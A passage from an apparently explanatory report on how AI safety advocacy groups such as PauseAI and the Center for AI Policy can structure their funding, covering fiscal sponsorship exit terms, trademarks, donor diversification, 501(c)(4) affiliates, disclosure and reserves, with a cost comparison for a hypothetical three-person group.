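Any help from the Center for AI Safety would therefore have been risky for both sides. The Center would have had to explain partisan statements it did not write, and Kremer, who campaigns against Big Tech billionaires, would have had to explain a link to a Facebook co-founder's money.

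### Safeguards and what they cost

The projects at Effective Ventures would have benefited most from written exit terms. These should say how much notice each side must give, when the sponsor will hand over money and records, and who will employ the staff in the meantime. The terms could not have released money that the FTX estate was claiming, but they could have made the departures quicker. A lawyer might charge a few thousand dollars to negotiate them, and a popular sponsor may refuse to change its standard contract. Groups can change sponsors. For example, the Agent Foundations Field Network, a research project, received its Survival and Flourishing Fund money through Ashgro in 2025 and through a different charity in 2026.

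PauseAI needed clear ownership of its name. Applying to register a trademark in the United States costs $350 for each category of goods or services, plus any lawyer's fees. Supervision is the greater burden, because under the Freecycle ruling the owner has to check what its licensees do and act when they break the rules. A volunteer organisation in fifteen countries may not have anyone to do that. The agreement should also cover the supporters' email addresses. PauseAI could explain the break to its supporters because it had a list of them, but a group whose list sits in its sponsor's account might be unable to tell them it has left.

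Having several funders would have helped the Center for AI Policy and 18 Million Rising, but it takes a lot of time. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for PauseAI US, describes a donation contest in which the group spent a great deal of time answering demanding questions and ranked very well, but did not get the prize. A few people who had read the discussion donated anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to make it easier to raise money from several sources with matching pledges, in which a funder promises, for example, two dollars for every dollar the group raises elsewhere.

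A group can also lose many funders at once. The Boston Foundation discusses reports that Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable stopped processing grants to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, after the Trump administration had it indicted. Fidelity and Vanguard run donor-advised funds for a very large number of people. A group with a hundred donors who all give through Fidelity could lose them all in a day, even if none had changed their mind.

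A separate 501(c)(4) is useful to a charity whose sponsor or lobbying limit is restricting its political work. The Center for AI Policy was already a 501(c)(4), so it needed a charity that could take foundation money for its educational work. Either way, the group has two boards and two sets of accounts, and staff have to record which organisation they are working for each hour. If the same donor funds both organisations, the second offers limited protection in a dispute.

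Disclosure would have helped Humans First the most. If it had announced at the start who founded it, where its founders worked and who funded it, The Dossier would have had much less to reveal. But disclosure also gives opponents the donors' names. Some donors will give less or nothing if a group publishes their names, and the group will have a weaker objection to a subpoena. A group can reduce these problems by naming only its large donors and telling them so before they give.

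Reserves would have given the Center for AI Policy more than 30 days. They would also have helped PauseAI, which expected its money to run out in October 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its main round in September and pay before the end of the year, so PauseAI could have won the grant and still missed payroll. But building reserves leaves less money for current work such as organising marches, and people who expect dangerous AI within a few years have an unusually good reason to spend now. Donors may also hesitate to give to a group that already has half a year's budget in the bank.

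### An example with three people and $300,000

Suppose three people expect to raise $300,000 a year for an AI safety campaign. They could join a charity as a Model A project, set up their own charity, or set up both a charity and a 501(c)(4). PauseAI US, which also has a staff of three, has had a budget of about $440,000, so the new group will have to be careful with money.

In this hypothetical comparison, a Model A sponsor charges 8 per cent. An independent charity might spend $25,000 a year on bookkeeping, payroll, insurance, tax returns and legal advice, and a second organisation might add $12,000. Both dollar figures are rough guesses and would vary a lot between states. In the third case, donors give $240,000 to the charity and $60,000 to the 501(c)(4), which pays its own overheads.

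| | Model A project | Own charity | Charity and 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or overheads | $24,000 | $25,000 | $37,000 |
| Left for salaries and campaigns | $276,000 | $275,000 | $263,000 |
| Most it can spend on lobbying | Whatever the sponsor allows | $60,000 | $96,000 |
| Part of that for appeals to the public | Whatever the sponsor allows | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| If the main backer leaves | Staff need a new employer | Staff keep their employer but may lose their pay | Same, unless each body has its own donors |

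The first two options cost almost the same, so cost is not a reason to prefer either. Model A is faster because the group can accept tax-deductible gifts as soon as it signs the agreement, without waiting for the IRS. The independent charity is safer in a dispute. If the three people publicly criticise one of the sponsor's donors, a Model A sponsor can tell them to stop and, as their employer, can dismiss them. An independent charity's donors can stop giving, but they can't dismiss the staff.

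The third option makes sense only if the group wants to do a lot of lobbying and has donors who do not need a deduction. It costs $12,000 more than a single charity and allows four times as much spending on appeals to the public, which a group that mainly trains volunteers and gives talks would not use. The figures also depend on the $60,000. If every donor wants a deduction, the 501(c)(4) will have little to spend except grants from the charity, and any grants for lobbying count towards the charity's own limit.

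Most groups like this should probably start under Model A and apply for their own charitable status straight away, much as PauseAI US did while Manifund held its donations. They could set up a corporation before signing with the sponsor, register the name and website to it, and let the project use both. The agreement could require the sponsor to transfer the remaining money to that corporation once the IRS grants it charitable status. A group that stays with the sponsor for a year pays $24,000. It can add a 501(c)(4) later if a donor offers money for lobbying.

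Building a reserve will be harder for the group. Three months of spending is $75,000, and saving that in the first year would leave about $200,000, enough for two reasonable salaries but hardly for three. Saving $25,000 a year would be easier but take three years. Even $75,000 would not cover the wait for a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant in 2026. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, and the money could have arrived as late as December. Eight months would cost the group $200,000, so it would need another funder in the meantime.
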